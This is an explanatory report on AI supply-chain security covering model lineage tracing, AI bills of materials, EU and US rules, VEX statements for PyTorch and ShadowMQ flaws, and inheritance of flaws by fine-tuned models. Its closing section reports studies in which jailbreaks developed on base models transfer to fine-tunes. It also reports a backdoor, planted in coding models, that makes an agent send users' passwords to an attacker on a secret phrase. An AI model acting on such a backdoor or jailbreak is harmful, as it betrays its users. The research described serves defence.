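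A missing parent does the most damage when someone searches for it and finds nothing. If the software firm never said that F came from B, the insurer's record for Q still looks well kept, with an identifier, a hash and F listed as an ancestor. When an advisory about B comes out, the insurer searches for B's purl, gets no result and wrongly concludes that it uses nothing made from B. A scanner that looks for known files would not catch the mistake, because Q contains none of B's files.

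A chain is incomplete if even one publisher doesn't name the parent, so longer chains are more likely to have gaps. If each publisher independently named the parent 80% of the time, a chain of two links would be complete 64% of the time and a chain of three links about half the time.

An empty ancestor field is also ambiguous. The model may have no parent, or its publisher may not know the parent or may want to keep it secret. CISA's advice to mark unknown and withheld information separately would help if publishers followed it for models. Without such marks, the insurer can rule out B as an ancestor of its models only by tracing every chain back to a model that its maker says was trained from scratch.

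### Recovering lineage from weights

A third party can often identify a model's parent without the publisher's help, most easily when the model's weights are available. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas two models trained from different random starting weights end up with quite different weights, even if their designs are identical. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used properties of the weights to reconstruct whole family trees, including which of two related models was the parent.

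Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned this kind of research into a tool that anyone can run. It works roughly like this:

1. The tool picks positions in the weights by a fixed rule, so that it samples the same positions in every model of the same shape. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between the two samples. This is 1 when the two sets of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
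3. It compares three other features, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and combines all four into a probability that the models are related.
4. It reports a match at 90% or above. Between 50% and 90% it says only that the evidence is suggestive.

A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. The tool can also read GGUF files, the format the insurer has. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to the same level as Q had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

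Bin Adil and Aamir tried the tool on 13 models with well-documented parents. It identified the right parent every time and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. Thirteen models is a very small test, though, since a tool that missed one parent in five would still identify all 13 correctly about 5% of the time.

The tool has known gaps. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had added layers to an existing model, although it reported that the layer counts differed. Some fine-tunes match two versions of Mistral-7B equally well, so if an advisory covered only one version, the match would not show whether it applied to them. No method of this kind can detect distillation, because a distilled model shares none of the original's weights.

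The tool can partly trace merged models. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents, so the sampled weights of the merged model are roughly the same average of the parents' samples, and the tool can solve for the proportions. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents, and if a real parent is missing, the tool may give weight to a grandparent instead.

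### Recovering lineage from answers

The deployer of a hosted model has no weights to compare and can only send it text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They give the suspected parent and the model under test the same random openings of sentences, and check whether both continue with the same token (a word or part of a word):

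`agreement = prompts with the same next token / all prompts`

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so agreement alone means little. The researchers also measure how often the model under test agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They declare a match only if its agreement with the suspected parent is significantly higher than with every control. They correct for the number of comparisons to keep the probability of a match arising by chance at 5% or less.

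They tested this method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80 to 90% of the real matches, and 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. Using more prompts found more real matches but also more false ones, because two models can resemble each other after learning from similar data, and a larger sample detects that resemblance too. The controls also have to be well chosen. With only four picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct.

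Nikolić and colleagues list the insurer's problem as one use of their method, where an organisation learns that a base model is flawed and has to find out which of its other models were derived from it. The organisation can collect the base model's answers once and reuse them for every test.

This older method is sensitive to how the input text is formatted. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested it on 770 pairs of models, and it found only 19.4% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, mainly because of formatting. A base model takes raw text, while a chat model usually gets the text inside a template, which changes the next word the model predicts. When the researchers used raw text throughout, the older method did far better and ranked the pairs slightly more accurately overall than their own method.

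Their own method, Stemma, avoids the formatting problem by using multiple-choice questions, where only the choice counts. It looks for 40 questions on which the source model confidently chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It prefers questions that an unrelated model answers differently. A model that repeats these unusual mistakes probably has the same origin. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variants to work out which copies are related.

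At a 1% false-alarm rate, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. It found 93.5% in a separate test with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, which is encouraging for hosted models. The model under test only has to answer questions, but the tester needs the source model's internal scores for each option. Anyone can get those scores if the source model is open, but probably only its provider can if it is hosted.

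Even a 1% false alarm rate can make many of the matches wrong. Suppose a large company tests 1,000 models, of which 20 really come from B. At the rates above, Stemma would find 17 or 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than a third of the flagged models would not come from B. A match also doesn't prove that a model descends from B. Zhang and colleagues count a base model and its chat version as related whichever is the source, so a match means that two models belong to the same family but doesn't show which came first.

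Two other methods can reveal more, but they need more access. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) works out which model came from which by using the probabilities that each model assigns to texts. A fine-tuned model fits its own training examples unusually well, and models made from it inherit that fit. The evidence so far comes from 25 family trees. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of the training data, because later examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones. That test needs the original training records, so only the lab that made B, or someone it trusts with those records, could run it.

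A method that lists possible ancestors and limits the chance of omitting a real one may best suit the insurer's negative conclusion. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. It starts with a pool of candidates and tests whether any is significantly closer to the model under test than the rest. If so, it moves the closest one to the list and repeats the test on those that remain. It stops when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than the others.

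With 50 candidate models, two of them real ancestors, the list included both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. The insurer could add B to the candidates, and B's absence from the list would then be evidence that B is not an ancestor. However, the mathematical guarantee strictly holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, and the experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters.

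Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide anything. That is reasonable for a volunteer who forgot to fill in a field, but a company that has copied a rival's model may well try to hide it. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate changes to the weights can defeat three of their four comparisons.

### Records signed during training

Whoever fine-tuned F had B's files on the computer at the time. Recording that fact then, in a form others can check, would be simpler than inferring it later.

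*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model and produces its bill of materials. A developer uploads a dataset, a base model and some settings. The platform then runs the training, hashes each input and output, records the software environment, and writes and signs a CycloneDX file. Anyone can use the platform's public key to check that nobody has altered the record, and compare the hashes with the files they hold. In the researchers' tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes and added almost no training time.

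Developers cannot falsify the record because they never run their own code on the platform. That restriction is also the platform's biggest drawback, because it limits developers to approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. The software firm could not have used it to fine-tune a language model. Other research projects let developers run more of their own code inside a protected area of the processor, which certifies what happened there. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this ties the record to particular hardware and that such protected areas have had security holes.

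If a platform of this kind had trained F, its record would contain the hash of B's files, and the insurer could match that hash to B by trusting the platform instead of the firm. But the record covers only training, and the volunteer made Q somewhere else, so the link from Q to F would still depend on what the volunteer wrote. No one can retroactively sign the training of the millions of models already on Hugging Face, so for those the insurer has only declarations and statistical tests.

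### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to include a software bill of materials (SBOM), in a common machine-readable format, in each product's technical documentation. This requirement, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

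The Act's SBOM requirement is of limited use to the insurer. The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, and a list that stopped there would have left out the invoicing program's copy of Log4j. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but can choose whether to give it to customers. The Act also defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether the SBOM has to list a file of weights. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so the volunteer probably doesn't have to provide an SBOM.

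The EU's AI Act applies directly to models. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026, but providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but not these duties.

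The documentation has to explain what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum contents, including the architecture, the licence and the type and origin of the training data. It does not mention parent models, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers includes a form for naming any general-purpose model that the provider modified.

This duty has two large exceptions. Providers of open models are exempt unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few fine-tunes use that much. If B is an ordinary open model, quite possibly neither the lab, the software firm nor the volunteer owes the insurer any documentation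 under these rules.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to write more detailed technical documentation, which covers software components and the origins of training data. But it does not specifically require an AI-BOM, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs.

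US federal policy has loosened. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, told them to get signed statements about secure development from software suppliers and allowed them to ask for SBOMs as well. It withdrew that policy in January 2026. Each agency now decides what to ask for based on its own view of the risk, and may still require an SBOM by contract. Under a separate memo from December 2025, agencies ask sellers of language models for documents such as model cards, but the memo's main purpose is to prevent ideological bias. Neither policy requires suppliers to provide an AI-BOM.

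### Why suppliers hold back

Friedman and Leiserson think suppliers and customers are waiting for each other. Customers do not know what to ask for because there is no agreement on what an AI-BOM must contain. Suppliers and toolmakers do not know what to build, and they have little reason to find out without clear requests from customers. Friedman and Leiserson think the voluntary G7 list does not settle what an AI-BOM must contain, partly because some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended to fill in consistently.

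A buyer who cannot see what is inside two products cannot reward the supplier who chose better components. I find this economic case for AI-BOMs more persuasive than general appeals to transparency. It explains why publishers leave the parent field empty even though filling it in takes only a minute, since they do the work and the benefit goes to a stranger several steps down the supply chain.

The memo proposes increasing both the supply of AI bills of materials and the demand for them. Industry, government and researchers would agree on a short list of minimum elements, and the suggested fields include model lineage. Customers could immediately start requiring suppliers to keep an internal inventory of models, data and software, and to use it to answer questions when a new flaw becomes public. The payment card industry's security standard already requires a similar inventory for software.

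Friedman and Leiserson warn that talks about an AI-BOM standard could drag on for years if nobody is going to demand the result. But they also warn that if governments required AI-BOMs before agreeing on the contents, suppliers would have to meet a different version for each customer and would probably oppose AI-BOMs altogether. Their model legislation therefore gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to write them into procurement rules.

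Cost is one of the main objections. Friedman and Leiserson share some of this concern and warn that companies could collect data that does little to reduce risk. They propose keeping the first list short, limiting it to information that suppliers can easily get, and making it uniform enough for software to handle. Some of that software already exists. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator that produces SPDX 3.0 records automatically and accepts plug-ins for different AI frameworks. Automation reduces the paperwork, but a generator cannot report a parent model that nobody recorded, as the results from Hugging Face show.

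The internal inventory is cheaper still because the supplier does not have to publish anything, but customers must take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims to the government and outside certification could keep suppliers honest.

A formal duty to supply an AI-BOM may not be enough. Permissive software licences already require people who redistribute a work to pass on its copyright notice, which usually means copying one text file. Yet Jewitt and colleagues found that only 5.75% of applications built on models with a proper licence and notice had kept the notice. Few people comply because hardly anybody checks. With a purchasing contract, the customer may check, and Friedman and Leiserson note that an AI-BOM that does not match the product could itself be a breach of contract.

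The harder objection is that many of the largest AI companies treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets, so the information is missing for the models that most people use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record the gap as a "known unknown". A customer with a particular worry, such as whether the training data came from a country with strict privacy law, could ask for a certificate or an outside assessment instead of the data.

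This is a fair answer for training data, which may be very valuable to a competitor. The name of a parent model is usually much less valuable, unless the supplier wants to hide that it built on someone else's work. A supplier could also keep the name private and still promise to tell customers when a flaw is found in the parent. If the software firm had marked F's parent as withheld, the insurer would still not know whether F was built on B, but it would know that its search had not ruled B out and which company to ask.

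## How do exploitability statements work for flaws in AI frameworks?

Flaws in AI frameworks are ordinary software vulnerabilities, so gaps in a model's lineage matter much less for them. Exploitability statements should therefore work at least as well for these flaws as for any others in AI.

CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch, is a good test case. PyTorch is a Python library for training and running models. The flaw lets a doctored model file run an attacker's commands on the computer that loads it, even when the setting meant to prevent this is on. According to the official record, the CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025), the flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier and is fixed in version 2.6.0. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

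The setting is `weights_only=True`, an option for PyTorch's `torch.load` function. Files in PyTorch's traditional format can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the option is meant to make the function reject anything dangerous. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), the advisory that contains the discoverer's report, notes that PyTorch's documentation called the option safe. Developers who knew `torch.load` was risky had turned the option on as a precaution, but it was faulty.

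The lookup works as it did for Log4j, and names can again cause trouble. The CVE Program calls the product "pytorch", but the package developers install is "torch", with the purl `pkg:pypi/torch`, so searching an SBOM for "pytorch" may miss it. GitHub's advisory gives the purl and lists 38 affected releases, which makes it the better source for an automatic search.

A scanner that only compares version numbers can also report a flaw that has already been fixed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a separate PyTorch update from Debian, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system. Debian usually adds fixes to the older release it already ships, so its copy of PyTorch may be free of the flaw despite having a version number below 2.6.0.

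### Three deployments

Suppose the insurer has three more products, all of which use PyTorch:

- The model tester lets staff try out models from Hugging Face. It has PyTorch 2.5.1 and opens the downloaded files with `torch.load`.
- The claims sorter sends each claim to the right department. It also has PyTorch 2.5.1, but it loads only the insurer's own signed files. These are in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and a description of their layout, with no room for instructions.
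- The photo checker estimates damage to cars. The insurer has already updated it to PyTorch 2.6.0.

A version comparison flags the first two products and treats them alike. On the day of the disclosure, the insurer could mark all three as "under investigation". After looking into each one, it could issue these statements:

| Product | Status | Justification or action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
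| Model tester 1.2 | Affected | Update to PyTorch 2.6.0 or later. Until then, open only safetensors files. | The SBOM lists torch 2.5.1, and the program calls `torch.load` on files from outside. |
| Claims sorter 2.3 | Not affected | Vulnerable code not in execute path | The loader rejects every format except safetensors. Neither the sorter nor its libraries call `torch.load`, and the sorter still works with that function disabled. |
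| Photo checker 5.1 | Fixed | None | The installed package is torch 2.6.0, and the product contains no older copy. |

The advice for the model tester can't be to turn on `weights_only=True`, since that is the protection the flaw defeats.

"Fixed" covers only this CVE. If the photo checker opened outside files with `weights_only=False`, which PyTorch's developers never claimed was safe, a doctored file could still run commands even though the insurer's statement was true.

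The claims sorter's two protections, its file format and its file signatures, support different justifications. The format keeps the faulty function from ever running, which is the claim in the table. If the sorter instead used `torch.load` on signed files, the function would run, and the insurer would have to argue that an attacker could not control it. CISA accepts that argument only if the attacker would need to exploit at least one other vulnerability. The insurer would have to show that nobody could get a bad file signed, which is harder than showing that a function never runs. The guidance for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, is to work through the justifications in a fixed order because the earlier ones are stronger and easier to verify. The insurer should therefore rely on the format and mention the signatures only as background.

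Even the easier claim takes work. CISA warns authors not to assume that a program follows a single path, because an attacker may be able to divert it. The definition in SPDX's *VexJustificationType* also covers unanticipated states of the product. Searching the sorter's own code for `torch.load` is therefore not enough, because one of its libraries might call the function to open another file.

A single change of settings could make the statement false. Suppose the sorter has a list of accepted file formats, and an employee adds PyTorch's traditional format to load an old model. The sorter now calls `torch.load`. If the signature check still works, the insurer may be able to use the weaker justification instead. If somebody has also turned off the signature check, the sorter is affected.

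None of this changes the sorter's version number, so a statement about "claims sorter 2.3" would still match the product after the statement became false. CISA lets authors invent their own product identifiers, so the insurer could limit the statement to "claims sorter 2.3, safetensors only", but it would still have to check that the running copy has that setting.

### One statement in four formats

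OpenVEX is a small format that contains only VEX statements. The core of the sorter's statement looks like this:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
  "products": [
    {
      "@id": "pkg:generic/insurer/claims-sorter@2.3",
      "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" }]
    }
  ],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
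  "impact_statement": "Loads only safetensors files and never calls torch.load.",
  "timestamp": "2025-04-22T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The document containing the statement gives the author. The time matters because later statements override earlier ones in OpenVEX. This statement therefore overrides the insurer's earlier "under investigation" statement, which can stay on file.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for complete security advisories from the standards body OASIS, which reports that version 2.0 is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153. A CSAF file splits the sorter's statement across several lists. Under OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), a draft of the next version, the sorter goes in the list of products known not to be affected, the justification goes under `flags`, and the explanation goes under `threats`. Under the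 draft, a file is invalid if it lists the same product as both affected and not affected by one vulnerability, or gives a product more than one justification.

In SPDX, an exploitability statement is a relationship that runs from the vulnerability to the product. The example in SPDX's *VexNotAffectedVulnAssessmentRelationship* shows how easy it is to choose the wrong justification code. Its code is for a component that is not present, but its explanation is that the product does not use the vulnerable part of the library, which implies that the library is there. A program that reads only the code would wrongly conclude that the library is absent, even though the file follows all the rules.

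CSAF, OpenVEX and SPDX all use CISA's five justifications. CycloneDX has nine of its own, and at least two of them could describe the sorter.

| Format | Status | Reason | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVEX 0.2.0 | `not_affected` | `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | `impact_statement` |
| CSAF 2.1 draft | `known_not_affected` | `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | `threats`, category `impact` |
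| SPDX 3.0.1 | `doesNotAffect` | `vulnerableCodeNotInExecutePath` | `impactStatement` |
| CycloneDX 1.6 | `not_affected` | `code_not_reachable` or `requires_configuration` | `detail` |

A statement's meaning can change when a tool converts it to another format. When a DevGuard user dismisses a finding, the tool exports the decision as "not affected" in OpenVEX and CSAF but as `false_positive` in CycloneDX. In CycloneDX, that status means the vulnerability was wrongly linked to the component. The CycloneDX export would therefore be wrong for the sorter, which does contain the faulty version of PyTorch.

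The receiving tool may then reclassify the statement. DefectDojo, which collects security scanner results, files "vulnerable code not in execute path" as a false positive and "inline mitigations already exist" as mitigated. A team that ignores old false positives may never look at the sorter again, even after someone changes its settings.

### Reasons that suit a deployer

CISA's justifications suit a supplier that ships the same product to many customers. The supplier doesn't know how each customer has configured the product or what firewall protects it, so it makes sense to let the supplier count only protections that users can't switch off. A deployer writing about its own system knows its configuration and firewall, which are often the reason a flaw doesn't matter there.

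CycloneDX's nine reasons for saying a flaw isn't exploitable cover these cases better than CISA's do. Two of them, `code_not_present` and `code_not_reachable`, are close to CISA's. Three apply when an attack needs a setting, another component or a certain environment that is missing. The other four apply when there is protection by the compiler, at runtime, at the perimeter or through some other control. The CycloneDX Python library lists the same nine for version 1.7.

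The table shows how some facts about a deployment fit the two schemes.

| Fact about the deployment | CycloneDX reason | Closest CISA justification |
|---|---|---|
| The product has no way to call the faulty function. | `code_not_reachable` | Vulnerable code not in execute path |
| The product calls the function only if staff change a setting. | `requires_configuration` | Vulnerable code not in execute path, while the setting stays as it is |
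| The company's firewall blocks outside access to a flawed server. | `protected_at_perimeter` | None, because the firewall is not part of the product and the company can change it |
| A filter stops most attacks. | `protected_by_mitigating_control` | None, because some attacks get through |

For the claims sorter, the second row is the best fit. The insurer could write:

```json
"analysis": {
  "state": "not_affected",
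  "justification": "requires_configuration",
  "detail": "torch.load runs only if accepted_formats allows a format other than safetensors. Checked in production on 22 April 2025."
}
```

This shows later readers which setting the claim depends on. An employee who wants to change `accepted_formats` can search for statements that mention it, and the insurer can review every statement with this reason whenever it changes a product's settings. "Vulnerable code not in execute path" would be equally accurate when the statement is written, but it would not show that the claim depends on a setting.

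The last reason in the table, a mitigating control, is a weakness of the CycloneDX scheme. The control only has to reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack, so an author can declare a product "not affected" when some attacks would still succeed. CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability* gives the example of a billing program that contains Log4j. The imaginary supplier declares the program "not affected" because it checks its input thoroughly, but still encourages customers to upgrade. A careful customer would read that status as "lower risk". It would be better to use this reason only for products with the status "exploitable" and to describe in the explanation how much the control helps.

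A conversion can also make a weak claim look strong. According to Black Duck's *SPDX 3.0 Data Fields*, the company's scanner exports every finding marked "mitigated" with the justification "inline mitigations already exist". An employee who marked a finding "mitigated" after adding a partial filter would unintentionally claim complete protection.

### Code that developers copied

In the PyTorch case, everyone with the flaw has the same package. A flaw is harder to trace when developers copy the faulty code into their own packages. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reported such a case in several inference servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it. These servers accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. Anyone who could reach the right network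 port might be able to take over the server.

Oligo first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found almost the same code elsewhere. The table shows what happened next, according to Oligo.

| Product | Identifier | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with a safe format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer, safe engine the default |
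| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check on who sent the message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with a safe format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None by November 2025 |

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces all of these flaws to Meta's code. Oligo gives specific evidence of copying for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and for Modular's server, which borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no such detail for vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. Their developers may have copied the code too, or made the same mistake independently, since the messaging library offers a convenient function that does exactly this.

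An SBOM doesn't show the connection because the copied file is part of SGLang, not a separate package that a generator would list. After the May 2025 disclosure, a deployer running SGLang with the same flaw could have searched its SBOMs for vLLM and found nothing.

The deployer could instead search for the messaging library, which is a real package. But the library isn't at fault, and many harmless programs use it, so the search would only produce a list of candidates. Somebody would have to check each candidate's source code for the unsafe function. SGLang's developers could have saved others that work by following CISA's advice to list pasted code as a copy of the original, or by naming vLLM's file as an ancestor in CycloneDX's `pedigree` field.

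The identifiers and dates differ because each project had its own copy of the fault and its own maintainers. Meta's repair left the fault in vLLM, and vLLM's repair left it in SGLang. Eight months passed between the first repair in the table and the last. The severity scores also differ. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* gives 8.0 for vLLM and 8.8 for TensorRT-LLM, and The Hacker News gives two scores for Meta's version, 6.3 and 9.3. A deployer that handles flaws in order of severity might have dealt with the same mistake at quite different times in different frameworks.

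A VEX statement refers to a vulnerability by its identifier, so a true statement can be misleading. A deployer with SGLang but no vLLM could have correctly declared itself "not affected" by CVE-2025-30165, with the justification "component not present", while its server was still open to the same attack. SGLang's fault had no CVE identifier, so the deployer had no public identifier under which to report it. CISA allows authors to create their own identifier for a vulnerability, and OpenVEX accepts private ones if everyone who receives the statement understands them. The insurer could use one internally, but other companies' scanners would not recognise it.

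Even when a flaw has an identifier, its fix doesn't always cleanly separate safe versions from vulnerable ones. BeyondMachines reports that vLLM's change of default did not completely fix the flaw. A deployer that installed the new release and then switched back to the old engine would still have had a vulnerable server, even though its version number looked safe. `requires_configuration` applies here too.

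A deployer could also cite its firewall, but would need to check that it blocks the port. Oligo found thousands of such connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in real use. Oligo sells software that watches for such attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but anyone can repeat the count by scanning the internet.

### How far the tools agree

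Several scanners can write their results as VEX files. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven of them on 48 containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The sample consisted of 32 containers picked at random, eight that had the most known vulnerabilities according to Docker Hub, and eight that had none.

The number of vulnerabilities reported for the whole set ranged from 191 to 18,680, depending on the tool. To compare two tools, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

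`similarity = findings both tools report / findings at least one tool reports`

Suppose two tools each report 100 vulnerabilities and have 80 in common. Together they report 120 different ones, so their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. The most similar pair in the study, Trivy and Grype, scored 0.694. No other pair scored above 0.38, and some pairs had no findings in common. No vulnerability appeared in the results of all seven tools.

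When the researchers gave the same SBOM to every tool that could read one, no pair scored above 0.44, so differences between SBOMs don't explain the disagreement. Some tools' results also varied with the type of input. Trivy's results from scanning the containers directly had a similarity of only 0.55 to its results from SBOMs it had generated from the same containers.

The choice of vulnerability database seems to matter most. Tools that used similar databases gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. Some of the disagreement between tools arises only because databases give the same flaw different names. The PyTorch flaw, for example, is listed as CVE-2025-32434, GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6 and PYSEC-2025-41. If one tool reports the CVE name and another the GHSA name, the study counts two different findings. But when the researchers kept only findings with CVE identifiers, agreement between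 Trivy and Grype rose no higher than 0.76, and agreement between most other pairs hardly changed.

The study measures agreement between scanners, not their accuracy. Nobody knows the correct list of vulnerabilities for these containers, so a scanner that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that is right. Churakova and colleagues recommend using several scanners with dissimilar results to miss fewer vulnerabilities. That would also combine the false alarms of every scanner, and false alarms were already the large majority of findings in the small projects that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand.

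We also can't learn much from the results about statements like the one for the claims sorter, because the tools match components to databases and none of them checked whether a particular company's settings made a flaw harmless. Two of the seven, OSV and Vexy, didn't give a status, which every VEX statement must have. The study does show that a VEX file from a scanner may be just an ordinary list of matches in a different format. A reader should check whether anybody has analysed the product before treating the file as more than that.

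Some projects write their statements by hand. The financial industry's open-source foundation, FINOS, hosts a program called 5-Spot whose maintainers add a short OpenVEX file for each new CVE found in a release. Other developers can review the file before it is added, and users can verify that the published collection is genuine. This is close to the best current practice, but the sample file in the instructions identifies the product as `pkg:oci/5-spot`, without a version. A maintainer who copied the sample could unintentionally make a claim about every release, including future ones.

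### Who writes "not affected"

Suppliers and third parties may write VEX statements, but CISA requires the author to be a person or an organisation. A tool may generate the text, and the document can name the tool, but the author is responsible for the document's content. CISA also recommends a digital signature that ties the document to its author.

A component and a product that contains it can have different statuses. PyTorch's maintainers can list torch 2.5.1 as affected, while the insurer lists its claims sorter, which contains torch 2.5.1, as not affected. The maintainers couldn't make the second statement because they don't know which file formats the insurer accepts. If the insurer had bought the sorter from a software firm, the firm could describe the normal settings, but only the insurer would know whether its staff had changed them.

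Suppliers have good reason to hesitate before writing "not affected", because the claim often depends on an expert's reading of the code, which a new attack can prove wrong. OpenVEX warns that two of its five justifications, on attacker control and inline mitigations, may be difficult to prove conclusively, and that attackers have often bypassed mitigations by slightly changing an existing attack. Suppose a supplier had dismissed an earlier problem with model files because its product always used `weights_only=True`. That justification would have been reasonable in 2024, but the PyTorch flaw showed in April 2025 that it was wrong, even though the product had not changed.

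Suppliers also have a reason to avoid saying "not affected". If they are wrong, customers may leave a real vulnerability open and blame them for it, whereas a wrong "affected" only leads to some unnecessary updates. Saying nothing is safer still for a supplier, since it doesn't have to cover all its products. Customers will therefore probably get fewer "not affected" statements than they would like, especially for flaws where the answer depends on how they use the product.

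Updating a framework is often easier than proving that its flaw doesn't affect a system. The insurer could spend days proving that nothing in the claims sorter ever calls `torch.load`, and it would have to check again after every change. If it instead updates the sorter to PyTorch 2.6.0 and tests it, it can write "fixed", which needs little more evidence than a version number. The "not affected" statement is then mainly useful for deciding what to update first. It lets the insurer deal with the model tester today and leave the sorter until the next planned release.

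## Do flaws in a base model pass to the models built on it?

Copying software doesn't change it, so every copy of PyTorch 2.5.1 has the same flaw. But the insurer's model Q has different weights from the base model B, because the software firm fine-tuned the model and the volunteer quantized it. A warning about B applies to Q only if the flaw survived both steps.

A derived model may be vulnerable to attacks developed on its base model, and it may inherit a backdoor planted in the base model. It may also be less safe than the base model, because training on a new task can weaken the refusals that the original developer taught it. Nobody would issue a warning about the base model for this loss, since the base model still has its refusals.

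### Attacks worked out on the base model

Most experiments on inherited attacks use jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models (7 to 13 billion parameters) on five ordinary tasks, such as coding and school mathematics. They then developed attacks on the base models and tested them on the fine-tuned models, using 100 harmful requests.

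A standard attack developed on a base model succeeded on its fine-tunes 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the base model. The same kind of attack succeeded 30% to 70% of the time when developed directly on each fine-tune. Attacks developed on the base model were between a third and a little over half as effective as those developed on the fine-tune.

The researchers designed another attack to carry over to fine-tuned models, using other fine-tunes of the same base model to learn which inputs were likely to keep working. It succeeded 63% to 89% of the time. The result shows what a determined attacker can do, not that most known attacks survive fine-tuning. For an advisory about one known attack, 9% to 40% is probably the better guide.

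Extra training on human preferences, a common way of teaching models to refuse, lowered the success rate of the stronger attack by only 5 to 13 percentage points. Results are similar for models that also read images. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that break a base model often fail on fully fine-tuned versions of it, but an attacker with access to the base model can still make images that work on those versions.

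These figures may not apply to the insurer's email assistant. Tan and colleagues tested harmful requests, but instructions hidden in other people's emails are a greater risk for the assistant, and fine-tuning could remove one weakness without removing the other.

### Planted backdoors

Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three coding models, so that a secret phrase made the model try to send a user's passwords to an attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They tested each model on 100 inputs containing the phrase.

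| Model size | Before further training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the reduction came from the examples. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor. When the phrase appeared early in a task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 tests, that rise could be chance.

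An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 52%. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the models misbehaved on 100 matching inputs without the phrase.

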